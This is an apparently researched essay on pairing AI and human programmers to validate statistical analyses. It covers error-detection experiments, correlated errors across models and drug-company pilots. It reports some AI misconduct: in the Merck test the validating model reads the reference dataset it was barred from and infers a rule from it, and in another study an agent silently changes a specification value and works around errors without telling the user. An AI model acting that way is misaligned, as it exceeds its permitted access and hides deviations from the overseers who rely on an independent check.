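In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors teams found in studies known to contain errors. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven one-day events in 2024. Each event included two published studies with coding errors that the organisers had already found but not yet made public. Some errors were in data preparation, such as a faulty merge, and others were in the analysis, such as control variables that did not match the article.

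The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results by running the authors' code, look for errors, and propose two further tests of the conclusions. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams could not read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
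|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time taken by those that did | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claims under test. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI-assisted teams may have trusted ChatGPT too much, but the experiment can't show that this was the reason. For only the errors that the organisers already knew about, the gap was small and could easily be due to chance.

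The teams missed an average of 85% of the known errors. The AI-led teams did worst, missing about 15 percentage points more than the human-only teams. They did not clearly report more false errors than the other teams, so their main weakness was missing real ones.

The human-only teams reproduced the results almost every time but missed most of the errors, which shows that reproducing a result and checking it are different tasks. The experiment provides no direct estimate for double programming, because the teams looked for errors by reading and running existing code and had no second program to compare it with.

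### Rerunning code since 2024

The AI-led figure of 37% is now out of date, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window and had to upload the files themselves. ChatGPT could run Python, but the studies' code was in Stata or R. An agent in 2026 can open a folder, install missing software, run the code and fix it if it crashes.

Alizadeh and colleagues measured the difference this makes with their 221 tasks from 54 social-science articles. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code completed every run, while Codex often got stuck on missing packages or on file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of the articles, meaning it got every task right, and Codex 36%. According to the same paper, when CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark of rerunning research code, appeared in 2024, the best agent scored only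 19% on its hardest tasks.

*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applied a similar approach to 384 political science studies. In its system, Claude decides what to do next and interprets error messages, but fixed programs do all the calculations. Of the 251 studies with accessible data and code, the system fully reproduced the regression estimates in 237, or 94%. Nearly all the failures were due to missing or restricted data. These results show that journals' rules on sharing data and code work, and that agents can now do most of the work of enforcing them.

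None of this shows that the agents can reimplement an analysis, because they had the original program and its output counted as the correct answer. Except for the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues included only tasks whose code gave identical results when people ran it three times.

Some tests of rerunning include deliberate errors. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), researchers broke R programs with wrong file paths, missing packages and syntax errors, and asked AI systems to repair them. These errors stop the program, whereas a validating programmer is mainly there to catch errors that let it finish.

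### Tests with planted errors

Several tests from 2026 planted errors that affect results, but the AI systems had to read the work rather than reimplement it. The best figures on both catches and false alarms come from *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026). The pipeline's developers planted 65 defects in its code, including a reversed sign and a confusion of degrees with radians, and made 69 harmless changes. Forty-seven of the defects reached an AI code review. Depending on the model, the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of these and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes.

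GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most defects of any model, but it also rejected the most harmless changes. The developers chose it anyway because they considered a missed defect worse than another round of review. In every false rejection, the reviewer called the accompanying tests inadequate, and it also objected to the code itself in only some of them. These false alarms might therefore be easier to dismiss than a number that does not match.

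For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology articles. The best single AI system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Reimplementation has an advantage in catching such omissions, because a reader can pass over a missing definition of the main outcome, but a programmer has to define the outcome before the program will run. Kohler's agents show that this advantage is easily lost if the programmer guesses without saying so.

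Agents that read code can find silent errors too. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers of statistical projects found code that ran normally but computed the wrong quantity. The human reviewers had not reported the problem.

Some evidence also suggests that redoing a calculation exposes problems that reading does not. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave an agent 111 published physics papers and asked it to reproduce their calculations. It came within 5% of the published value for 76% of the 571 quantities it attempted. Without being asked for criticism, it also raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers, and it found 85 of these only after running a calculation.

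In one case the agent calculated an energy difference in tungsten disulfide as 429 units, compared with 571 in the paper. Its result for a related material in the same paper was within 2% of the published value, which suggests that its method was sound. Huang later looked up laboratory measurements for tungsten disulfide, which are between 400 and 410, so the agent had probably found a real error in the paper. A second implementation is meant to catch such errors, although here the agent knew the published values from the start.

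Huang concludes that criticism comes from reproducing a paper and not from reading it, but the agent's instructions probably made the difference look larger than it is. The agent was told to reproduce the papers, so it had little reason to comment on them before it began calculating. In a separate test on one paper, Huang told an agent to list its concerns before using any tools, and it listed 14. Most of the 88 concerns have not been independently confirmed, so they cannot be used to estimate an error-detection rate.

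Researchers do not appear to have published a test in which they plant errors in a production program and have an isolated AI agent write the second program. A simple version would take little work with Kohler's archive. A researcher could change the original code so that it reverses an inequality or duplicates some rows of data, run it to get a wrong table, and compare that table with the ones the agents have already produced. The agents never saw the published results, so their tables are as independent of the altered version as of the original.

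Such a test would probably make the agents look better than they are. Somebody who plants an error at random is unlikely to choose the same mistake the agent made, so there would be few matching errors. The coding errors that Brodeur and Valenta's group used would be a harder test, because researchers made them by accident and an AI agent could make some of the same ones.

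## Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Different AI models make many of the same mistakes. They fail on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance, and when two of them are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. A different model still seems to be a better check than a second copy of the same one, but how much better it is for statistical work is uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from programming problems and multiple-choice exams.

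A comparison misses an error only when both programs give the same wrong answer. Studies of AI-written code mostly measure how often programs fail together, which gives an upper limit on the errors a comparison would miss. Studies of exam questions mostly measure how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, and few studies measure both rates.

### The missile experiment with AI programmers

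Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the original specification, the entry test of 200 cases and the million random cases that followed. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode, running 23 models between them. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entry test. Most of the other 21 never delivered the required program or crashed immediately, and only four gave a wrong answer.

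The 48 programs were very good, and 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 429 cases, 29 standard deviations more than the roughly 115 expected if programs failed independently.

Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Three of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the minimum enclosing circle, the smallest one that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

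Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weak spots in the specification. That fits two conditions where programmers could calculate an angle in two ways that are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ by more than the specification's rounding tolerance. But the circle conditions seem clear enough. The agents apparently used a familiar formula that solves a slightly different problem, and a second programmer who knows that formula may well make the same mistake.

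Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The published counts imply that 16 of the programs failed on exactly the same 419 cases. Models from several companies wrote these 16 programs, four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust.

Suppose one of these 16 is the production program and somebody picks the validating program at random from the other 47. There is a 57% chance of picking a program that never failed, in which case comparing the two outputs would expose all 419 errors. There is a 32% chance of picking another of the 16, in which case the comparison would probably expose none, because the outputs are yes/no values and both programs contain the same mistake.

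By this measure, the AI programs were more alike than the students' programs. Over all pairs of AI programs, the second failed on at least 11% of the cases where the first failed, or at least 27% if one very bad program is left out. For the students' programs, the figure was between 1% and 3%. The AI programs were also more reliable, since only six of the 27 students wrote a program that never failed.

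Extra versions still helped despite shared failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and let the majority decide each case. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Part of this improvement came from two better programs outvoting one that failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting could not correct the geometric mistake when two of the three programs had made it. The worst groups failed on 419 cases.

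The experiment used only one problem. That problem has been public for four decades, so the models may have seen solutions during training. Each model made only one attempt in each language, so the results do not show how consistently a model repeats its own mistakes.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) covered many more problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, and asked for solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. They used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Five attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41% that failed a few basic tests, much as Knight and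 Leveson had screened their students' programs.

To test for independence, they compared programs in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, and the failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is:

F₁ × F₂ / T

The score for a pair is the number of shared failures above this expectation, divided by the standard deviation. For example, if two programs each fail three of ten tests, the expected number of shared failures is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. Because the expectation is based on each program's failure count, a program does not look correlated with others just because it fails often.

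The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, compared with the zero expected if failures were independent, and about two-thirds of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. The calculation assumes that all the tests are equally hard, so some of the excess comes from difficult tests rather than similarity between the models. Shared failures make one program less useful for checking another, whatever their cause.

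On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average score rose to 3.39. Programs probably fail together more on unusual inputs, but the size of the rise is hard to interpret because the score depends on the number of tests. Two programs that fail on exactly the same inputs score 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with 20. The problems had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

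Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit of voting the programs achieved:

share of the gain achieved = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability with voting if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

Reliability here is the chance of passing every test. If it rises from 0.88 to 0.91 when independent failures would have raised it to 0.95, the group has achieved 0.03/0.07, or 0.43, of the possible gain. In the study, reliability was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The groups of three achieved 0.43 of the possible gain, and the groups of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the shares were only 0.27 and 0.24.

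### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the model helps more than changing the programming language, and that changing the prompt helps least. Ron and colleagues, who did not vary the prompt, found that changing the language or agent system made only a modest difference. No change tested in either study made failures independent. The table shows the share of the possible gain from voting in groups of three, from Nogueira's study, and the proportion of failing pairs with identical failures, calculated from the counts in Ron's.

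| What the programs share or vary | Voting gain if the same | Voting gain if different | Identical failures if the same | Identical failures if different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (or agent system, for identical failures) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 65% | 55% |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 63% | 55% |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | Not tested | Not tested |

The prompt had almost no effect, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Telling one copy of a model to be the production programmer and another to be a sceptical checker therefore probably won't, on its own, make their work much more independent.

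Changing the language made a modest difference. A model that picks the wrong circle in Python will probably pick it in Rust too.

The model a team switches to matters a good deal. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged only 0.80 on ordinary inputs and achieved 59% of the possible voting gain in groups of three, whereas Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 2.40. No combination of models was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which passed every test 98% of the time. This is a serious objection to voting, but it matters less for double programming, where a weaker program cannot outvote a correct one.

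Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they had failed. On one problem, which was to decide whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs had 16 different failure patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals such as the grid's size instead of looking at where the values were. A mistake like this can affect different inputs in different programs. When it does, comparing the programs over many inputs would expose it, even though the programmers had misunderstood the problem in the same way.

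Some of the shared failures would also be harmless in double programming. Many programs failed together because they were too slow on large inputs or ran out of memory. A statistical analysis that fails this way produces no number to report, so somebody will notice. The study counts these as joint failures, so it overstates the risk of a wrong result going unnoticed.

The models tested were older or smaller than the best available now. The strongest were GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1 mini, and the researchers left out the largest commercial systems partly because of cost. The exact rates may not apply to today's agents, which can run and correct their own programs.

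### How often two wrong answers match

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The study used the published answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

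Two models from different companies on the HELM leaderboard gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers who compared the models found no public information connecting them. A team that picks its second model just because it comes from a different company could therefore end up with two models that make nearly the same mistakes.

Two smaller tests showed the same tendency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Haiku, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions.

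| Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on HELM | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku, 15 questions | 67% | 31% |
| 15 models on Colombian law | 87% | Not given |

On the legal questions, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so checking for disagreement would have flagged many of the vote's mistakes.

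These percentages are probably higher than the rate at which two wrong analyses would match, because an exam question has only a few wrong options, and exam writers usually make them tempting. But a shared convention can lead two programmers to the same wrong number even without a list of options.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer to six of 198 graduate-level science questions, and to none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, all four gave a reaction's energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the expected answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. The models shared the convention of reporting energy per mole. Statistical work has many such conventions, such as which group is the reference category and whether a percentage includes patients with missing answers.

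Different models' errors are also correlated when they make rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on such estimates and found an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. With a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. Highly correlated estimates can still differ, however, so a comparison of exact numbers could still find discrepancies.

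The closest measurement for computer code comes from Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*. They generated six programs for each of a set of easy contest problems and counted two programs as behaving the same if they gave identical outputs on every test. They then looked at the problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong. When one model wrote all six, at least five programs shared the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for one model and 49% for another. When each model wrote three of the six, the figure fell to 6%.

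This is the best evidence that a different model catches matching errors that a second copy of the same model would miss, because a group of five identical wrong programs in the mixed set must include programs from both models. But both models were small, and the result does not give the rate of matching errors for a single pair of programs.

### Turning shared wrong answers into missed errors

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models the questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. This rate was between 2% and 47% for four pairs they chose to illustrate the range.

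These rates can understate the share of production errors that a comparison would miss, because they are calculated over all cases where at least one model is wrong, including false alarms, where only the validating model is wrong. If both models are equally accurate, a rate of 47% means that the comparison would miss between 47% and 63% of production errors, depending on how often both models are wrong but give different answers. A rate of 2% means that it would miss between 2% and 4%.

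Comparing two of these models' answers to exam questions could therefore miss more than half of the errors or almost none, depending on the pair, so an average over many models is a poor guide to any particular pair.

### Do better models agree more when they are wrong?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. According to their statistical model of the HELM results, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points on HELM and seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where sharing a base architecture adds another eight.

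*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar result for models that judge other models' work. The errors of its ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

This seems to conflict with the coding study, in which stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models. Programs written by the same stronger model still failed in similar ways.

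One explanation is that the studies measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs fail on the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Stronger models could fail together less often but give the same wrong answer more often when they do. Suppose a weak validating model fails on 40% of a weak production model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Comparing their results would miss 24% of the production model's errors. For two strong models, the rates might be 20% and 75%, and the comparison would miss 15%. If the strong validating model instead failed on 35% of the production model's errors, the comparison would miss 26%, so stronger models could make the check better or worse.

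Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models appear to share mistakes. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. As models make fewer real mistakes, such questions account for a larger share of their apparent ones. *When LLMs Agree* includes a question whose official answer is B, but all four models tested chose D. The key may be wrong, or the models may share a misconception.

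Weaker and stronger models also make different kinds of errors. In the coding study, weaker models often failed together because they chose slow methods, which stronger models avoided. Removing those easy failures made the stronger models look more distinctive, but the harder mistakes that remain in current models could still be widely shared. Neither study shows whether two of today's best agents would make the same mistakes when writing the same analysis.

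### Choosing a second model

A team might be able to predict whether two models will make similar mistakes. Tieman and Markou used a file-compression program to measure how much two models' answers to 100 open-ended questions had in common. If compressing the answers together saves a lot of space, the models write in similar patterns. After correcting for chance, the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers about half as much as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of the answers did not predict shared errors in the same way.

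The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a check. Comparing the two models' errors on a few old analyses with known answers would probably be more informative, because it tests them on the kind of work they will do.

If only one model is available, changing the form of the task may help. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each programming task into formal logic twice, using two notations built for that task so that the model could not convert a formula from one to the other piece by piece. They accepted a translation only if the two versions were logically equivalent. The proportion of accepted translations that were correct was 12% higher than with the best alternative method on one set of tasks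 and 43% higher on another.

Using two notations worked only when their structures differed. R and Python may be too similar, since a model can write the same plan in both. Requiring the two programs to use different methods might help more. For example, one could build the patient group by removing everyone who is ineligible, and the other by adding everyone who qualifies. No one appears to have tested this for statistical programs.

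A different model may also help with reviewing existing work, although the evidence is weaker. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. One review by that model in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the Claude model.

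The improvement does not show that the difference between the models mattered, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may have been the better reviewer. Song left out one set of reviews because most of their text appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, and could not check the other same-model reviews against the model's original output. The automatic scoring looked for Korean keywords, although many of the Claude reviews were in English. Because the models were reviewing existing work, the experiment provides little evidence of how often they would make the same mistakes when writing an analysis themselves.

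### What happens in data analyses

No published study appears to have had two AI models write the same statistical analysis and counted how often their wrong numbers matched. In a few similar tests, models shared some tendencies but also differed in ways that a comparison would expose.

The clearest shared tendency is in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, where Claude Code and Codex ran an analysis that many human teams had done. Neither agent's estimates differed detectably from the human teams' for the separate questions about jobs, unemployment and income differences. But for a scale that combines several questions into one measure of support for social policy, both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction. The researchers suggest that the agents tended to build the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams chose their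 questions for more varied theoretical reasons.

Neither way of building the scale is necessarily wrong. But a company that used one of these agents to check the other could get closely matching results and accept the choice without examining it, whereas a human programmer might have questioned it.

Two agents can also interpret the same instruction differently. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each built the same kind of analysis from one specification, which asked for simulated signals with a strength between 7 and 50. Claude Code silently raised the minimum to 8, apparently because that was the threshold for detecting a signal, and Codex did not. Neither agent pointed out the ambiguity. Comparing the simulated datasets could have exposed the difference.

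The specification also contained three technical errors, including a file number that was off by one. Both agents worked around them, but only Codex told the user. If two agents work around an error in the same way without reporting it, their results will agree, but the error will remain in the specification for the next person who uses it.

Running the same agent again can catch some errors. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had agents prepare and analyse published neuroscience data several times. The quality of the result changed by at least one grade between runs on more than a fifth of the subtasks, and on about 5% it ranged from a match to an incorrect answer. A few subtasks were consistently hard. Repeated runs should therefore expose an agent's occasional slips, but they will not expose a misunderstanding that persists across runs, as with the missing eyes in the Moorfields data.

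The most recent comparison, *NIBench* (2026), tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra agents could decide whether the evidence supported various scientific claims in brain imaging. With access to the data, both were right 73.1% of the time, but not about the same claims. On one question, seeing the data changed Claude's usual answer from wrong to right for one claim and from right to wrong for three. GPT-6 Astra improved on seven claims and got worse on none.

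The disagreements came from how the agents interpreted their results. For one claim, both found that six of 36 participants with two warning signs of Alzheimer's disease had developed dementia, compared with two of more than 340 participants without them. In one run, Claude treated a finding as well supported because 94% of its alternative analyses were statistically significant. Those analyses all reused the same participants, and Claude's own confidence interval included zero. Comparing the agents' conclusions could have raised questions about a case like this, but comparing their calculations probably would not have.

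## How are human and AI programmers paired in regulated statistics?

Drug companies that have described their methods mostly use AI to draft the production program and leave the checking to people. The most detailed test of AI as the validating programmer comes from Merck. It shows that Claude can follow a good specification closely, but it doesn't show how many production errors Claude would catch. American and European regulators have published general principles for AI in drug development, but these don't address AI as a second programmer.

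### Four ways to pair programmers

| Production and validation | What the two programs share | Who answers for the work inside the company | Where human time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, then AI | Specification, source data, common conventions | The production programmer, and whoever approves the AI system's check | Writing the production program and investigating discrepancies |
| AI, then human | The same, plus anything the validating programmer sees of the AI system's draft or plan | The programmer who adopts the draft, and the validating programmer | Correcting the draft and writing the second program |
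| Two instances of one model | The same, plus the model's habits and often its prompts | The people who approve the plans and results | Reading plans and investigating discrepancies |
| Two different models with a human adjudicator | Specification, source data, mistakes common to many models | The adjudicator | Settling disagreements |

The sponsor is responsible to the regulator in all four cases. A footnote in the FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) makes this explicit for safety monitoring after approval, where sponsors must meet their obligations "regardless of the technology utilized".

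The first pairing changes existing practice the least. A person writes the production program as before, and the AI system takes over the second programmer's work. Investigating false alarms can easily use up the time saved on writing. The production programmer shouldn't investigate alone, because they would be tempted to blame the AI system every time.

If AI drafts the production program instead, a person still reads the specification independently, but the company saves less because it still pays for the second program. The check weakens if the validating programmer sees how the AI system interpreted the rules.

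Pairing two instances of one model requires the least human programming, but the two also have the most in common. In the contest-programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, combining programs from one model achieved much less of the possible benefit than combining programs from several models.

When two different models program the same analysis, the adjudicator sees only the results on which they disagree. In the earlier hypothetical example with uneven difficulty, an adjudicator who settled every disagreement correctly would still miss about 17 errors that both models made. No drug company appears to have published a test of this pairing.

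### How Merck's validating programmer works

Yan and Zhang designed their framework for two instances of Claude, one writing the production program and the other the validating program. They cite an estimate that validation takes 30% to 50% of all programming effort, and they want to reduce that effort while keeping a separate second program.

An isolation barrier separates the two instances, each of which has its own login credentials and permissions. The validating instance receives the specification and the SDTM data, but the system blocks its access to the production code, logs and results. The system also records all of each instance's inputs and outputs, along with the model version.

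Before writing any code, the validating instance has to produce a derivation plan, which Yan and Zhang call a trace tree. For every derived variable, the plan lists the relevant line of the specification, the source data, the calculation, any unusual cases, and a test the result should pass. The date of first treatment, for example, is each patient's earliest dosing date. The specification doesn't explain what to do if part of that date is missing, so the plan flags this for a person to decide.

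A human programmer reads the plan, corrects it and settles the flagged questions before the model writes the program. The model adds comments that link each step to its entry in the plan, so the reviewer can check whether the code does what the plan describes without guessing its intent.

The plan is an improvement on filling gaps silently, as some of the agents that rewrote social-science papers did. But it is only a statement of intent. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and the program could depart from it.

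The framework also sorts datasets by difficulty. If a dataset has many complex variables or unclear rules, a person reviews it more closely. Automatic checks then look for impossible values and bad programming habits, including any sign that the program has read the results it is supposed to check.

### What the Merck test measured

Yan and Zhang tested the framework on public files from an Alzheimer's disease trial with 254 patients. They had Claude write validating programs in Python for five analysis datasets and compared the output with the reference datasets supplied with the trial. The design pairs two instances of one model, but only the validating side ran, so the test is closer to the first pairing, in which an AI system checks somebody else's work.

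A variable's match rate is the proportion of records on which the AI system's value agreed with the reference. For each dataset, the table gives the average match rate across variables and the lowest rate for any single variable.

| Dataset | Records | Variables compared | Mean match | Lowest match | Ambiguities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 254 | 27 | 99.6% | 93.7% | 6 |
| Side effects | 1,191 | 10 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 2 |
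| Time to an event | 254 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Laboratory results | 37,132 | 5 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 0 |
| Cognitive test scores | 12,463 | 6 | 97.1% | 90.9% | 2 |

The test covered 51,294 records, and the model flagged 11 ambiguities. These figures are impressive for an early system, but the averages understate the remaining work. Eleven of the 54 variables had at least one mismatch, so if the reference datasets are right, a team using this system would have had false alarms in a fifth of the variables it compared. In the cognitive scores, the visit number was wrong for about 1,130 records.

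Baseline weight had the lowest match rate in the patient dataset, differing for about 16 of the 254 patients. Yan and Zhang attribute this to uncertainty about which visit counts as the baseline, the same problem as in the blood pressure example. In a real trial, the discrepancy would have been useful because it could have alerted the programmers to this ambiguity.

All 13 automatic checks for impossible or inconsistent values passed. One confirmed that the change in cognitive score equalled the current score minus the baseline in 7,829 records, even though many visit numbers in the same dataset were wrong. Such a check can pass when a program assigns a score to the wrong visit, because it tests only whether the values are consistent with each other.

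The timed stages took about 84 minutes, including 46 minutes of human review. The review covered 138 entries in the derivation plans, at about 20 seconds each. That may be enough time to approve the rule for a patient's sex, but not to check the protocol for how the trial defines a visit window.

Yan and Zhang compare their timing with an estimate of three to five programmer-days for the same work by hand. The estimate comes from people who know the data, since the test had no human control group. The 84 minutes exclude another 10 to 15 minutes of work on unclear variables, and in their conclusion Yan and Zhang put the whole effort at about a day. The saving was probably substantial, but the test can't show how large it was.

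### Which of the claims hold up?

The test planted no errors in a production program, so it can't be used to estimate how many the AI system would catch. It measures agreement with presumably correct results, and a system could agree partly because it follows the same conventions as whoever built the reference datasets. The trial's files are public, so some of them may have been in Claude's training data.

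Yan and Zhang conclude that all the remaining mismatches came from ambiguities the model had flagged before it wrote any code. But by their own figures, the model flagged none in the laboratory dataset, where a variable that marks each result as low, normal or high disagreed with the reference in about 1,400 records. They say this happened because one version used the label "N" and the other "NORMAL". A difference in labels alone would usually affect every record, not 3.8% of them, so this explanation seems incomplete.

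The visit numbers are also a doubtful case. Yan and Zhang write that the specification maps visits to time windows "differently than our initial interpretation". If so, the specification did contain a rule, and the mismatch came from misreading it. That would be a validation error, which better specifications might not prevent.

Even if the model had flagged every ambiguity, the human reviewer was still supposed to resolve each one before the model wrote the code. A mismatch on a flagged rule would mean that the reviewer had chosen a different answer from the reference or had left the question open.

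The most serious failure was a breach of isolation. The specification required small trial sites to be pooled into one group but did not define "small". The model flagged the missing threshold, but its program for the patient dataset then read the reference version of that dataset and inferred the rule from it. The standard prompt's instruction not to invent rules or refer to production results did not prevent this.

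The automatic code review caught this, the only one of 207 findings that Yan and Zhang's system rated as high severity. Most of the others were about things like long functions. Yan and Zhang argue that the isolation barrier would have blocked the program in real use. That is plausible if the barrier works as designed, but the test did not enforce it, so the main safeguard remains untested. If the pooled sites were among the 27 variables compared, their perfect match has no value as a check.

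The results may also be better than an ordinary trial would produce. The specifications for four of the five datasets met five of the six criteria on Yan and Zhang's checklist for AI use, and Yan and Zhang expect many real specifications to do worse. The agent planned 138 derivations, but the comparison covers only 54 variables. The system for sorting datasets by difficulty also assigned the cognitive scores to the route with less human review, and they turned out to have the lowest match rate.

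Yan and Zhang expect two instances with the same weights to make the same errors of interpretation, and therefore rely on the human reviewer for independent judgement. But that reviewer starts by reading the model's interpretation, and would be a stronger check if they first wrote down their own reading of the difficult rules. Yan and Zhang recommend running the system alongside ordinary validation before depending on it. Doing this in several trials could supply the missing figures if the teams recorded which production errors each kind of validating programmer found.

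### AI drafts the program and people check it

Johnson & Johnson has published the best measurements for the second pairing. Rothe, Kalappurakal and Liu (2026), in *Next-Gen Statistical Programming*, describe a tool that uses Claude to draft R programs for tables, listings and graphs. Nine experienced programmers made 329 attempts to recreate outputs from nine completed studies with the tool. In 55 of these attempts (17%), the program produced nothing they could evaluate.

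| Output | Average time with the tool | Programmers' estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.8 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Tables | 0.9 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Listings | 0.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

Timing stopped when the draft program arrived, before the programmers had run it or checked its output. These figures therefore overstate the time saved on a finished table, possibly by a lot if the draft is hard to correct. The programmers also estimated the comparison times from experience instead of writing the programs by hand.

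Accuracy rose when programmers asked for further drafts, but they were comparing each draft with an output the company had already validated. A new trial has no such output. If a team used the validating programmer's results as the target instead, it would be revising one program until it matched the other, and the final agreement would be weak evidence that the results were correct.

After the test, the company raised the number of points where the tool stops for human approval from two to six, mainly because the tool had difficulty with tables. The programmer is still responsible for making the draft work, and the company then applies its usual risk-based validation. This is a cautious way to introduce AI, since a faulty draft still has to pass the same checks as a program written by a person.

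Companies disagree about how much freedom to give AI with particular data. Rothe and colleagues give derivations in the patient dataset as an example of routine work that an agent could do within set limits, with automatic checks. Finnemeyer and Phares rate that dataset as high-risk, and the Merck system singled it out for closer human review. The more cautious view seems right, because automatic checks would detect a patient who appears twice but might miss one whom the program wrongly left out of the safety analysis.

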